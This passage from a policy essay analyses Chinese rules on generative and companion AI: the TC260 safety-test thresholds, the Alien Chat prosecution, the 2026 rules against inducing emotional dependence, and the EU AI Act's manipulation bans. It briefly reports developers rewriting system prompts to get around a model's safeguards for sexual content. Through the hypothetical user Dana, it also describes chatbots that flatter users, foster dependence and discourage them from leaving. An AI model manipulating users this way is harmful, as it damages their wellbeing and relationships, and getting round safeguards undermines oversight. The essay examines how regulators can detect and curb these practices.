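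The Measures also treat the operator much like a publisher. Article 9 makes it responsible as a producer of online content, even for sentences that no employee wrote or chose. Under Article 14, an operator that discovers illegal content must take steps such as halting its generation and transmission and removing it. It must also correct the problem, for instance by retraining the model, and report to the authorities. Retraining matters more than removal for a chatbot, because the only person who will ever see a reply has usually read it by the time the operator finds it, whereas other people might still read a post.

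Two provisions mainly concern the service's effects on users rather than its content. The duty not to endanger psychological well-being applies to the whole service, and Article 10 requires effective measures against overreliance and addiction among minors. Read broadly, either could cover a relationship harm, but in practice much depends on what operators have to test.

### How operators test for the 31 risks

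TC260 released its document in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published English translations of both.

Both documents divide the five groups of Article 4 into 31 risks. Eight concern prohibited content such as subversion and obscenity, nine concern discrimination, five are commercial violations and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, grossly inaccurate content and unhelpful content, mainly concern services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information and psychological counselling. The main numerical tests are the same in both documents:

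| What the operator checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy material |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
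| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The operator first samples each source of training data, such as a website, and rejects any source above the 5% limit. It then filters the data it has collected from the remaining sources, using human checks, classification models (which work like the filter on Dana's messages) and a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update weekly. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums account for only 2,500 keywords. The operator chooses the subjects of the rest, and no keyword has to concern harm to anyone's health.

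To test the trained model, the operator writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it monthly. Each of the first 17 risks needs at least 50 questions and each of the other 14 at least 20. The operator draws 1,000 questions or more, collects the answers and calculates what the standards call the qualified rate:

Q = (answers that contain none of the 31 risks) ÷ (all answers sampled)

Q, the share of sampled answers that pass, must be at least 0.90, both when people judge the answers and when software does. Ordinary users would normally see a lower failure rate than the 10% allowed, because the test questions are meant to provoke unacceptable answers. Endangering someone's physical or mental health is one of the 31 risks and needs only 20 questions. A model could fail all 20 and still pass, because 100 of the 1,000 sampled answers may fail.

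Two more question banks, each with at least 500 questions, test refusals. One contains questions that the model should decline, covering the first 17 risks. The other contains questions that it should answer, on subjects including Chinese history, culture and customs, gender, age, occupation and health. Without the second bank, an operator could get a perfect safety score with a chatbot that refused everything.

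The last step before launch is filing. Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. Under TC260-003, the operator may do the assessment itself or hire a third party. The assessor marks each requirement as met, not met or inapplicable, and the operator submits the report with its filing. If the operator assessed itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the report. An important update to the model calls for a new assessment.

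Neither document requires a test that runs over several turns or sessions, although researchers have built such tests. The prescribed tests involve putting questions from a bank to the chatbot and judging its answers. Operators have to keep a running count only of what users enter. Under TC260-003, an operator must take measures, such as suspending the service, when a user enters illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets the operator set and announce its own limits. Both documents also require staff to monitor the live service and collect complaints. An operator could use that work to study how its chatbot treats people over several weeks, but neither document requires it to.

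It is uncertain how strictly the authorities apply these requirements. In its introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET questions whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

### The Alien Chat prosecution

Criminal law is a harsher form of enforcement. Cao (2026) reports in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* that the makers of Alien Chat, a companion app, marketed it to young people as a source of intimacy and emotional support. The app came out in mid-2023 and ran on a language model from abroad. By April 2024 it had more than 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of them paying, and had collected 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in fees. That month, after users reported the app to the authorities, police arrested two of the people behind it, and the service closed.

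In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both of producing obscene material for profit, sentencing one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The main evidence was a sample of 12,495 chats by 150 paying users. Police examiners classed 3,618 of the chats, or 29%, as obscene. These came from 141 of the 150 users, according to the Yangtse Evening Post's (扬子晚报) *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026).

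The court held the developers responsible because they had written and repeatedly changed the system prompt to get around the model's built-in limits. In one version, they told the model to expect explicit sexual content. The court also found that the developers knew about the 2023 Measures but had not carried out a security assessment or filed with the cybersecurity authorities.

The defence disputed both the purpose of the prompt and the harm. Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the developers, said his client had edited the prompt to make the companion livelier and better at meeting users' emotional needs. South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) quotes his argument that these were private, one-to-one chats that the users had steered. "So, did this harm the users in any way?" he asked. The article places the Measures after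 the arrests, but they had taken effect eight months before the arrests. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, doubted that a developer who at most helps users to generate pornography should be punished when the users are not. On the other side, the lawyer Xu Hao told Cao that a chat may look private, but the model and platform behind it are open to the public.

The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal in January and May 2026 and gave its final ruling on 3 December. It left both sentences unchanged but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit. Liu (刘, 2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, traces how the alleged offence changed for one defendant. The police detained him for producing obscene material. When they referred the case, they added illegal use of an information network. The prosecutors then charged him with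 disseminating, the trial court convicted him of producing, and the appeal court settled on both. The confusion is understandable, because a chatbot writes each sentence for one reader and delivers it at the same moment, which makes producing and disseminating harder to separate than they are for a book, where the author does one and a bookseller the other.

In a similar case, a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, sentenced six developers to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months for producing obscene material. They had got around a model's safeguards to sell sexual chats and pictures. The developers argued that the users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the developers had built, so the developers controlled the output. Legal Daily's (法治日报) *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026)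 also quotes the judge, Zhu Zhanglin, who wants courts, when sentencing, to distinguish public circulation from closed interaction and to allow for the way AI inflates the number of items.

Her distinction makes sense for obscenity, which does more damage the further it spreads. But it is the wrong way round for relationship harm, because private conversations repeated every night are the setting in which a user can come to depend on a chatbot.

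According to press reports, the Shanghai courts judged Alien Chat by its content. The examiners counted obscene chats, and they would have found none if the app had kept the same people talking for just as long without sexual content. The reported findings do not cover how long people used the app, whether they found it hard to stop, or what they gave up to use it. The trial court did mention that the developers ranked popular characters and rewarded the people who created them, but it treated this as a way to attract more users to the chats.

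### What a content list does well

Developers can find out in advance what a list forbids. The Alien Chat developers may have been unsure whether they would legally count as producers or disseminators, but they could hardly have thought that Chinese law permitted a commercial service for explicit sexual chat.

Testing is also quick. The three tests of the model's answers involve at least 1,600 questions, which would take a reviewer about 53 hours at two minutes each. A regulator that distrusted the result could ask the chatbot its own questions and compare the results.

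Lists of forbidden content work best when the harm is contained in a single message. Without knowing anything about a user's past, a reviewer can see that a chatbot should not send sexual material to a child or encourage anyone to commit suicide.

None of the 31 risks on the Chinese list mentions suicide or self-harm by name. A message encouraging suicide would come under the general heading of endangering health, for which the standards require few questions and no keywords. Regulators could easily fix this weakness by adding a category, which is another advantage of using a list.

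### Where a content list fails

Some replies are dangerous only because of what the user has said before. Suppose a user tells a chatbot in March that she has stopped eating lunch and feels proud of it, and in April she asks how many calories a banana has. The correct answer is about 105. A friend who remembered what she said in March might ask how she was eating before answering. A tester who takes the banana question from a question bank would mark the plain answer as acceptable, because the test doesn't include her earlier message.

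The qualified rate also does not depend on who received the answers, when, or in what order. If everything an assistant wrote to one lonely user over two months were instead scattered among a thousand users, Q would be the same, even though the one user would have heard every night that the chatbot understood her best and each of the thousand would have heard it perhaps once. No pass mark can fix this, even 100%.

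Lists also lead operators to block too much, because they risk prison if they let obscene material through but only a user's annoyance if they refuse a harmless question. After the arrests, some developers lengthened their lists of sensitive words, strengthened their filters and invited users to test them, according to Beijing News reporting cited by the South China Morning Post. A longer word list that blocks pornography can also block a teenager's description of an assault.

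The 5% limit on wrongful refusals gives some protection, but mainly for subjects the question bank must cover. These include health but not grief, loneliness or relationships, so an operator could make its chatbot avoid those three subjects entirely and still pass.

Enforcement can also cause the same kind of grief as an operator's decision to withdraw a companion. When Alien Chat closed, its users lost their companions without warning. Their attachment is irrelevant to a court dealing with obscene material. Reports of the case give the number of users and the fees they had paid, but not how they coped.

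### Dana's eight weeks under the list

Suppose Dana lives in China and her assistant has passed every test and completed its filing. An inspector obtains all eight weeks of her conversations and compares each message with the 31 risks.

| Week | Nearest listed risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1: essay on the First World War | Promotion of violence | Acceptable, as it describes a war without promoting violence |
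| 3: the assistant raises the quarrel | Infringement of privacy | Acceptable, as it repeats to Dana only what she told it |
| 5: it missed her and understands her better than her friends do | False and harmful information; endangering mental health | Acceptable as a single message |
| 6: "already leaving?" | Endangering mental health | Acceptable |
| 8: three hours a day, no friends | None | There is no message to judge |

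The Week 5 sentence comes closest to a violation, because an inspector might argue that software cannot miss anyone and the sentence is therefore false. But the category covers information that is both false and harmful, and it is listed with subversion and terrorism in a group about threats to public order. If it included fond exaggerations, it would also cover much of fiction. The health category fits better, though it would be hard to argue that one affectionate sentence endangers a healthy 16-year-old. Dana's own messages would not trigger the rule on repeated forbidden inputs, and her conversations get a perfect score of Q = 1.

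The provisions that are not about content help the inspector a little more. Article 10 requires the operator to take effective measures to keep minors from becoming overreliant or addicted. The 2025 standard makes this concrete by requiring that guardians be able to set limits, for example on time. A one-hour limit set by Dana's parents would have cut off most of her use by week 8. It would have had no effect in week 3, and would have treated an hour of "already leaving?" the same as an hour of algebra. If her parents had set no limit, the operator would still have met this part of the standard, because an assessor checks only that the setting exists.

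A determined regulator could go further and rely on Article 4 of the Measures, which forbids services to endanger psychological well-being and does not limit the danger to a single message. The standards narrowed this rule by listing endangering health among the risks to look for in each answer. An official could accuse Dana's operator of breaking the Measures even though it had passed every test, but would have to prove that the assistant had endangered her, and there is no agreed way to do so. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that the 2026 Measures add limits on chatbots designed to simulate emotional bonds.

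## Adding dependence to the list: China's 2026 rules on emotional interaction

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the 2026 Measures, which govern anthropomorphic (human-like) AI services. The rules took effect on 15 July. They forbid operators from inducing emotional dependence, which the tests under the 2023 Measures did not cover. The new rules supplement the older ones, so operators must still follow the older rules too, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

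Singer and Sheehan point out that China has long limited the time minors may spend on video games, and has now applied such anti-addiction methods to AI for the first time. Chinese policy discussions often cited the American lawsuit over a teenager who died after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. There were also cases in China. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang [董 and 汪], 2026) cites state media reports from June 2025 that a chatbot app had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist.

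### Which services the rules cover

Article 2 covers services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in mainland China, according to the full translation in City-Yuwa's (シティユーワ法律事務所) *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The interaction can be in any medium and includes care, companionship and support.

The December 2025 draft was broader. In the English version in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, it covers any such imitation that engages in "emotional interactions with humans". Singer and Sheehan observed that almost every public chatbot could fit that description. The final text requires the interaction to be "continuing" and excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research.

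However, the exclusion applies to these services only if they do not involve continuing emotional interaction. The rules do not cover a tutoring app that just explains fractions, but they may well cover one that also asks a pupil every evening how she feels and comforts her.

Duan, Wang and colleagues (段, 王, 2026) treat continuity as the deciding test in *AI拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun. On their reading, the Measures cover long-term companionship but not a single conversation with a customer service bot. The Measures do not define how long an interaction must last to count as continuing. This matters most for general-purpose assistants, since the same product may offer continuing emotional interaction to one user and only help with spreadsheet formulas to another.

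The word "emotional" is also unclear. Jia and Long (贾 and 龙, 2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, noted that the draft left it open to interpretation, and Dong and Wang make the same complaint about the final text. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, a member of the standards committee TC260, which has invited submissions for a technical standard to accompany the rules. Under his test, a dialogue counts as emotional interaction if it meets two of three criteria:

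- The system has an active ability to recognize emotions.
- What it recognizes affects its replies.
- It replies in a "structured empathetic style".

An engineer could apply this test to a product more easily than the word "emotional" alone. But a language model usually has no separate component for recognizing emotions. It detects sadness in a message the same way it detects the subject, so the first two criteria may be hard to tell apart. Hong proposed the test for the draft, and it does not measure whether an interaction continues.

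Dong and Wang would instead limit the rules to services whose main function or characteristic is to build, maintain or strengthen a continuing emotional relationship, and would list examples such as AI pets and simulated relatives. This would give companies more certainty, but it might exempt a general-purpose assistant that had become someone's closest companion, because companionship is not its main function. Dong and Wang point to New York's 2025 law, whose criteria are personalized memory, unprompted emotional interaction and sustained conversation. Those criteria would cover such an assistant more readily than their own wording, unless one of New York's exceptions applied.

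Lawyers also disagree about whether the rules apply to foreign operators. Jia and Long thought the draft could cover a service offered from abroad to people in China. Latham & Watkins thinks the final rules probably do not, because, unlike the 2023 Measures, they do not mention foreign providers.

### What Article 8 forbids

Article 8 lists activities that are off limits to anyone providing these services. Its seventh item is a general reference to other laws. The other six are these:

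| Item | What the operator must not do | What an official would need to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate content that endangers the state or spreads obscenity, violence, rumours and the like | The message |
| 2 | Generate content that encourages, glorifies or hints at self-harm or suicide, or that abuses the user verbally | The message |
| 3 | Generate content that draws out secrets or personal information | The message |
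| 4 | Generate content for minors that may lead to unsafe imitation, extreme moods, bad habits or other harm to their health | The message and the user's age |
| 5 | Pander excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships | Conversations over time and the user's life outside them |
| 6 | Lead users into unreasonable decisions through psychological manipulation and so harm their rights and interests | The conversations, the decision and its consequences |

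Items 1 to 4 are content-category rules. Item 2 fills a gap in the 2023 standards, whose 31 risks did not mention suicide or self-harm by name. Items 5 and 6 are effect-based rules and do not contain the word "content".

Item 5 is new in the final version. The draft's list forbade services that damage social relationships, in the same item as false promises, but the draft mentioned dependence only outside the list, where it barred operators from designing for it. According to Duan, Wang and colleagues, the reason for the new prohibition is that a chatbot that is always patient and positive may change what users expect of other people and weaken their ability to deal with them. The experiments on sycophancy lend this some support, since users of a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world interactions.

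Suppose an official had to prove a case under item 5 involving a delivery driver who has talked to a companion chatbot between orders every day for six months. The driver often complains about his brother, the chatbot always takes the driver's side, and he has stopped calling his brother.

The official must first show that the companion pandered excessively to its user. Its constant agreement does not prove this, because he may have been right. A better test would be to describe the same quarrels to the model from the brother's side. If it sides with whoever is speaking, it is pandering. Even then, the Measures do not define when pandering becomes excessive.

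The official must next show that the driver is dependent on the companion. He spends a lot of time with it, but he may have trouble stopping or may just enjoy it. The official must also show that the service induced the dependence, when loneliness could have caused it instead. Finally, the damage to his relationship with his brother happened outside the app, so the conversations give only his side of it, if they mention it at all.

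The official may not even need all of this. City-Yuwa's translation reads as a chain in which pandering induces dependence and damages relationships. Duan, Wang and colleagues paraphrase pandering and inducing dependence as separate acts, either of which might be enough if it damages real relationships. It is unclear from the text whether the operator must have intended any of this.

Evidence about groups of users would be stronger than evidence about one driver. Operators routinely compare versions of a product by randomly assigning users to them. If a more agreeable version made people use the service for longer and find it harder to cut down, that would be good evidence that the design induced dependence. Article 29 requires operators to cooperate with inspections, so an official could ask for the results of these comparisons. The results would still provide little evidence about users'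 friends and families, whom the operator does not observe.

This rule probably appears in a list of forbidden content partly out of habit. Chinese internet regulations have long opened their conduct rules with such a list, and adding an item is easier than inventing a new kind of provision. Listing the rule also turns a general worry about addiction into a firm prohibition. Duan, Wang and colleagues call this prohibition one of three red lines, along with those on life and health and on manipulated decisions.

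The disadvantage is that companies may treat item 5 as another category for their filters. Latham & Watkins' summary lists all of Article 8 under "Prohibited content / content moderation" and advises operators to check training data and filter outputs. That advice is sensible for the first four items. For item 5, a filter could remove a few possessive or flattering sentences, but it would miss a companion chatbot that takes the user's side in a slightly different way each night.

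Item 6 should be easier to enforce, at least where money is involved. Duan, Wang and colleagues give improper sales pressure and investment advice as examples. If a companion tells a user that a real partner would buy the 500-yuan gift, and he buys it, the official can point to a message, a payment and a loss. The official still has to show that the companion manipulated the user and that the purchase was unreasonable, but doesn't have to show that the user's social life declined over six months.

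### Goals, intimate roles, data and exits

Article 10 prohibits operators from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Planning documents or staff bonuses might reveal such a goal, but few companies would write it down. A manager who sets a target of 20% more evening use can say that dependence was never the aim. The article also requires operators to be able to warn of excessive dependence, guide users on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health. These abilities are easier to check than a goal, because an inspector can ask for a demonstration.

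Article 14 bans operators from offering minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or similar intimate relationships, even with their parents' consent. The draft would have allowed emotional companionship for minors if a guardian agreed. Other anthropomorphic services require consent only for children under 14. Operators must also identify minors and switch them to a minor mode, in which guardians can receive risk alerts, see an overview of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

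An inspector could test the ban by opening an account as a 15-year-old and looking for a girlfriend character. That makes it a fairly practical feature rule, though it depends on operators finding out users' ages. It also depends on the role a character is sold in. After a month, a study partner may behave in much the same way as a boyfriend, but only the character sold as a boyfriend is clearly illegal for a minor.

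According to Xin (辛, 2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, the drafters also removed a ban on services that simulate an elderly user's relatives and a right for guardians to demand the deletion of a minor's chat history. Geopolitechs had criticized the deletion right with the example of a 16-year-old who has confided in a companion for years, until a parent decides that the child is addicted and has the whole history erased. Under the final rules, parents can see an overview of use and impose limits.

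Article 16 gives users the right to copy and delete their interaction data, including chat histories. Operators may not pass the data to others without clear consent, unless a law allows it. They also need separate consent to train models on interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information. The draft had required separate consent for training on any interaction data. Singer and Sheehan correctly expected the agencies to relax this requirement, since Chinese companies rely on such data to improve their models.

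These rules do not stop a chatbot from using a disclosure to influence the person who made it. If a user mentions in May that her father never praised her, a companion chatbot can tell her every night in June that it is proud of her. The operator can allow this without sharing the disclosure or training a model on it. Article 16 treats the disclosure as a matter of data protection, although it affects the relationship because the chatbot remembers it.

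Article 19 requires operators to give users an easy way to leave. When a user asks to leave through a button, a spoken command or a keyword, the operator must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction. The banned conduct closely resembles the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in five of six companion apps, as Xin noted of the draft. This is the easiest of the new rules to test, because an official can repeat the De Freitas experiment on a new account without knowing anything about the user's friends or feelings.

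An operator could argue that "I should go to bed now" is neither a command nor a keyword, even though it shows that the user is leaving. If regulators accepted that argument, the ban would not cover most of the farewells in the research, because people say goodbye to companion chatbots much as they do to each other.

### Assessments and fines

Article 22 of the 2026 Measures also requires an operator to assess the risks of its service and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office. This duty applies when the operator launches the service or adds anthropomorphic functions, or when new technology significantly changes the service. It also applies when the service has at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when it poses risks to national security or the public interest. The authorities can order an assessment as well.

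Article 23 lists what the report should cover, including safety measures, training data, responses to users in extreme situations, complaints, protection for minors and elderly people, and the number, ages and usage time of users. Of these user figures, only usage time bears directly on dependence, and it is a poor measure alone. A report could show that a tenth of users spend three hours a day on the service, but not whether any of them have tried to stop. An operator could include that information under the article's general heading for other important matters, but the article does not specifically list it.

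The provincial office reviews the reports each year. It can order a new assessment if the operator failed to do one properly, and can inspect the company on site.

The draft had no fines, and those in Article 30 are small. They apply where no other law or administrative regulation sets a penalty. The authorities can start by warning or publicly criticizing the operator, ordering it to correct the problem, and having it suspend new registrations. If the operator refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). Where a violation endangers people's lives or health and causes actual harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

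The highest fine is about 5.5% of the 3.63 million yuan that Alien Chat collected in fees. New York's 2025 law allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Xin, so two days of violations there could cost as much. For a large company, an order to stop the service is a greater threat than the fine. Under Chinese law, a developer whose companion produces obscene chats may go to prison, while one whose companion makes people dependent may get only a warning under these Measures. A cautious company will therefore still put more effort into filtering sexual content than into preventing dependence.

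### The withdrawals of July 2026

Several large Chinese assistants let users create agents, which are chatbots with a character and history of their own. Some users had made partners, friends or versions of dead relatives. As the rules took effect, three of these assistants withdrew the feature, while specialized companion apps carried on. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, compiled the following details from company notices and press reports:

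| Service | What happened | What happened to chat histories |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Withdrew its agent feature on 30 June | Users had to copy or screenshot them beforehand |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Withdrew agents on 15 July | The company announced that users could view and save them until 15 October |
| Qianwen (Alibaba) | Withdrew agents on 10 or 15 July; reports describe the scope of each date differently | Users had to save them before the shutdown |
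| Maoxiang (ByteDance) | Continued, with blocks in minor mode and two-hour reminders | The service remained open |
| Xingye | Continued, but minors had to give a guardian's details, had fewer characters and could not use it from 10 pm to 6 am | The service remained open |

The press had reported the Doubao and Qianwen notices by 4 July, 11 days before the main shutdown. Article 20 requires operators to give notice before ending a service but sets no minimum notice period.

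The dates suggest a connection with the Measures, but Yuan and colleagues warn that timing does not prove that the rules caused any particular withdrawal. The Measures do not ban user-made agents, and their ban on virtual partners applies only to minors. Companies could have kept the agents for adults and checked ages, as companion apps are expected to do under the rules. Perhaps they found the checks and assessments too expensive for a free feature, feared how regulators might interpret item 5, or wanted to end the feature anyway.

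The rules may have encouraged general-purpose assistants to drop user-made characters and may have moved some of their users to apps built for companionship. Doubao's notice, for example, recommended Maoxiang, an app from the same company, for creating new agents. Whether this shift protects anyone depends on whether the specialized apps are safer, and we can't tell that from the withdrawals alone.

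### What users said on RedNote

Yuan and colleagues studied reactions on RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese social network, from 10 April to 10 August 2026. Their 55 searches combined terms for the shutdown with terms for AI relationships and found 4,035 posts with images. A language model classified 1,556 of these as relevant. On a test set of 200 posts, its classifications matched the researchers' agreed judgments 94.5% of the time.

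The researchers then sampled 120 posts from before, during and after the shutdown, 89 of which were still available when they collected the discussions. They sorted these posts, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, under 21 codes, such as moving a companion to another platform or blaming the company. Two coders working independently on the last 30 discussions agreed well (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

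Some users kept their accounts and waited for their companions to return. Others copied personality descriptions and chat histories to a different service or tried to run a model themselves, which takes equipment and skill. One person who was advised to run a model replied that they had no computer. Volunteers shared export tools and helped strangers sort their records.

Users who saved their records often could not restore their companion. One user's transferred companion referred to events that had never happened between them. Another user felt as though they had lost their lover a second time. Some had better results, including one whose companion still talked naturally and had access to details from earlier conversations. Users judged whether it was the same companion by its memory, its tone and how it treated them, all of which depend partly on the underlying model. Article 16 gives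 users a right to copy their data but not the model, so it helps them keep a record of the relationship more than it helps them continue it. One user also reported that Doubao's export option was unavailable.

Users disagreed about who was responsible for Doubao's withdrawal. Some blamed the rules, and one commenter wrote that the authorities had already investigated several platforms. Others suspected that the companies preferred business customers or wanted to move people to paid products. One post argued that if the new rules were the reason, more permissive companion services should face restrictions too. The poster suspected that the company wanted to steer users to Maoxiang and urged them not to move there. A commenter replied that Maoxiang had different safeguards and was meant for role-play. Users did not settle whether the two services were similar enough to compare.

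Many users were willing to accept some regulation. They suggested age checks, reasonable fees, time reminders, stronger protection for minors, longer notice and read-only access to old conversations. They objected that adults should not lose a companion because of risks to children, and some said theirs had been their only emotional support.

The study shows that the withdrawals hurt some people, but not how many. People who did not care, or who were relieved to stop, had less reason to post. Some commenters may never have had a companion. Of the 34 sampled posts from after the shutdown, 14 disappeared before the researchers could collect the discussions, so the study is weakest on how people coped later. It also has no measure of dependence before July, and cannot show whether the people who grieved most were those item 5 is meant to protect.

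### Criticism by Chinese scholars

Dong and Wang welcome the Measures but want them to distinguish companies that supply models from those that operate apps. A business that supplies a model to hundreds of apps may not know that one of them uses it as a virtual girlfriend. The app's operator sets the character, sees how long people stay and earns money from the app. The draft defined providers without separating the two, and the final text drops the definition. Dong and Wang would place most duties on the app's operator. The model supplier would become responsible for a dangerous use if it knew or should have known about that use and did nothing.

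Dong and Wang also object that the Measures recognize vulnerability mainly by age. Under these rules, a 35-year-old man with severe depression is an ordinary adult until he shows signs of distress, when Article 13's duty to intervene may apply. They propose that operators assess users before unlocking intense features, such as a customized partner, much as banks check whether a risky investment suits a customer. Users could submit medical records or take a questionnaire, and could challenge the result.

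This would catch some people whom an age limit misses, but it would also require companion apps to collect information about mental illness, which many users would rather keep from them. Dong and Wang accept the privacy risk and would ban commercial use of the results. Their proposal on consent is less convincing. They say a user's chosen contact should not control access to the service. Yet their draft clause would require that contact's consent before an operator could provide companionship to someone with a mental health problem, and a lonely patient may have nobody to ask.

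Xin compares the Chinese draft with the first New York and California laws. In her view, the American laws treat users as rational individuals who may choose their own relationships, and intervene mainly when there is a risk of suicide or self-harm. The Chinese rules treat users as vulnerable people with families and social ties, and regulate how chatbots are designed. As an example, she cites the first version of California's SB 243, which would have stopped operators from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. Legislators removed this provision after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify it.

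Her contrast has become less sharp since New York added a ban on unsafe companion features for minors in 2026. She also credits China for what its rules aim to do, and concedes that the effectiveness of both approaches is untested. In an August interview in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), after the Measures had taken effect, she said that their principles still had to be turned into design requirements that engineers could implement and auditors could check. She also called for clearer limits on how far platforms may intervene in users' lives.

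The official case for the rules puts more weight on prevention. Geopolitechs summarizes a commentary by Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which accompanied the draft. Li named three aims: protecting human dignity, preventing dependence and protecting life. He also cited the government's policy of encouraging companion AI, which helps explain why the Measures regulate adult companionship without banning it.

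Singer and Sheehan suggest that lawsuits may work better for continuing harms to individuals, and detailed technical rules for larger threats. If they are right, a system run mainly by administrators is not well suited to dealing with dependence. The Measures require operators to handle complaints but do not give users a right to compensation, so the driver who lost touch with his brother would need an official to take up his case or another law under which to sue.

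### Dana at 16 and at 19

Suppose Dana's eight weeks take place in China after 15 July 2026. In week 1, her general-purpose assistant only helps with homework. If that were all it did, the exclusion for education would apply. By week 5 it has told her that it missed her, and she talks to it every day, so a regulator could reasonably call this continuing emotional interaction. The operator would reply that the product is a study and work tool. Article 2 does not say whether a service's purpose or its actual use determines if the rules apply, so either side could win.

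If the Measures do apply, Dana's age makes a considerable difference:

| Rule | Dana at 16 | Dana at 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Content that may harm minors (Article 8, item 4) | Could apply to week 5 or week 6 | Does not apply |
| Pandering and dependence (Article 8, item 5) | Could apply, but hard to prove | The same |
| Virtual partners and relatives (Article 14) | Probably does not apply to a friend | Does not apply |
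| Minor mode (Article 14) | Her parents could see her use and set limits | Does not apply |
| Reuse of the quarrel (Article 16) | No violation | No violation |
| Obstructing exit (Article 19) | Could apply to "already leaving?" | The same |

For a 16-year-old user, item 4 may help an inspector more than item 5. It requires only that a message *may* affect a minor's mental health, and an inspector could argue that this is true of a chatbot that claims to understand a teenager better than her friends do. The inspector would not have to prove that Dana withdrew because of the chatbot. The obvious weakness of this argument is that a sad song may also affect a teenager's mental health. If regulators read item 4 that broadly, operators would have reason to make their chatbots avoid emotional subjects with minors, even when a minor needs to talk.

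Minor mode could do more for her if the operator has identified her as a minor. In week 5 her parents could see that her use had risen from 20 to 90 minutes a day, and could ask her about it before she stopped seeing her friends. But the overview might not show them what the assistant had written.

Item 5 best describes what worries people about Dana, at either age. The sentence about her friends is good evidence of pandering, and three hours a day may suggest dependence. But an inspector who had only her conversations could not tell whether the assistant caused her withdrawal or whether she could cut down, and so would probably fail to prove the case.

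At 19, Dana could have a virtual boyfriend under the Measures, and her parents would have no right under Article 14 to see how much she used the assistant. But if she had created the boyfriend as an agent on Doubao, she would still have lost him on 15 July. She would keep the ordinary assistant, including its memory of the quarrel.

That leaves the goodbye in week 6, when the assistant asked Dana, "already leaving?" An inspector can read this as an attempt to keep her in the conversation without knowing why she stopped seeing her friends. The operator could answer that the assistant asked one question and that she was free to close the window. Under Article 19, the dispute would be whether her goodbye was a request to exit and whether one question is enough to obstruct it.

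## Judging manipulation by its effects: the EU AI Act

The EU banned manipulative AI well before China did. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits some practices outright, and two of its bans matter for chatbots. Article 5(1)(a), the manipulation ban, concerns AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b), the exploitation ban, concerns systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children and certain other groups. Both have applied since 2 February 2025. They are effect-based, meaning they depend on what a system does to people, so the same sentence can be harmless in one product and part of a violation in another.

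Both bans apply to any AI system, so an authority does not have to decide whether a general-purpose assistant has become a companion, as it would under China's 2026 Measures. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, which is far more than the fines under the 2026 Measures.

### The elements of each ban

| Element | Manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation ban, Article 5(1)(b) |
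|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Selling, supplying or using an AI system in the EU | The same |
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Objective or effect | Materially distorting someone's behaviour | The same |
| Informed decision | The technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make one, and so leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Not required |
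| Harm | The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The same |

An authority must establish every element, as well as a plausible causal link from the technique or exploitation to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats this link as a separate condition.

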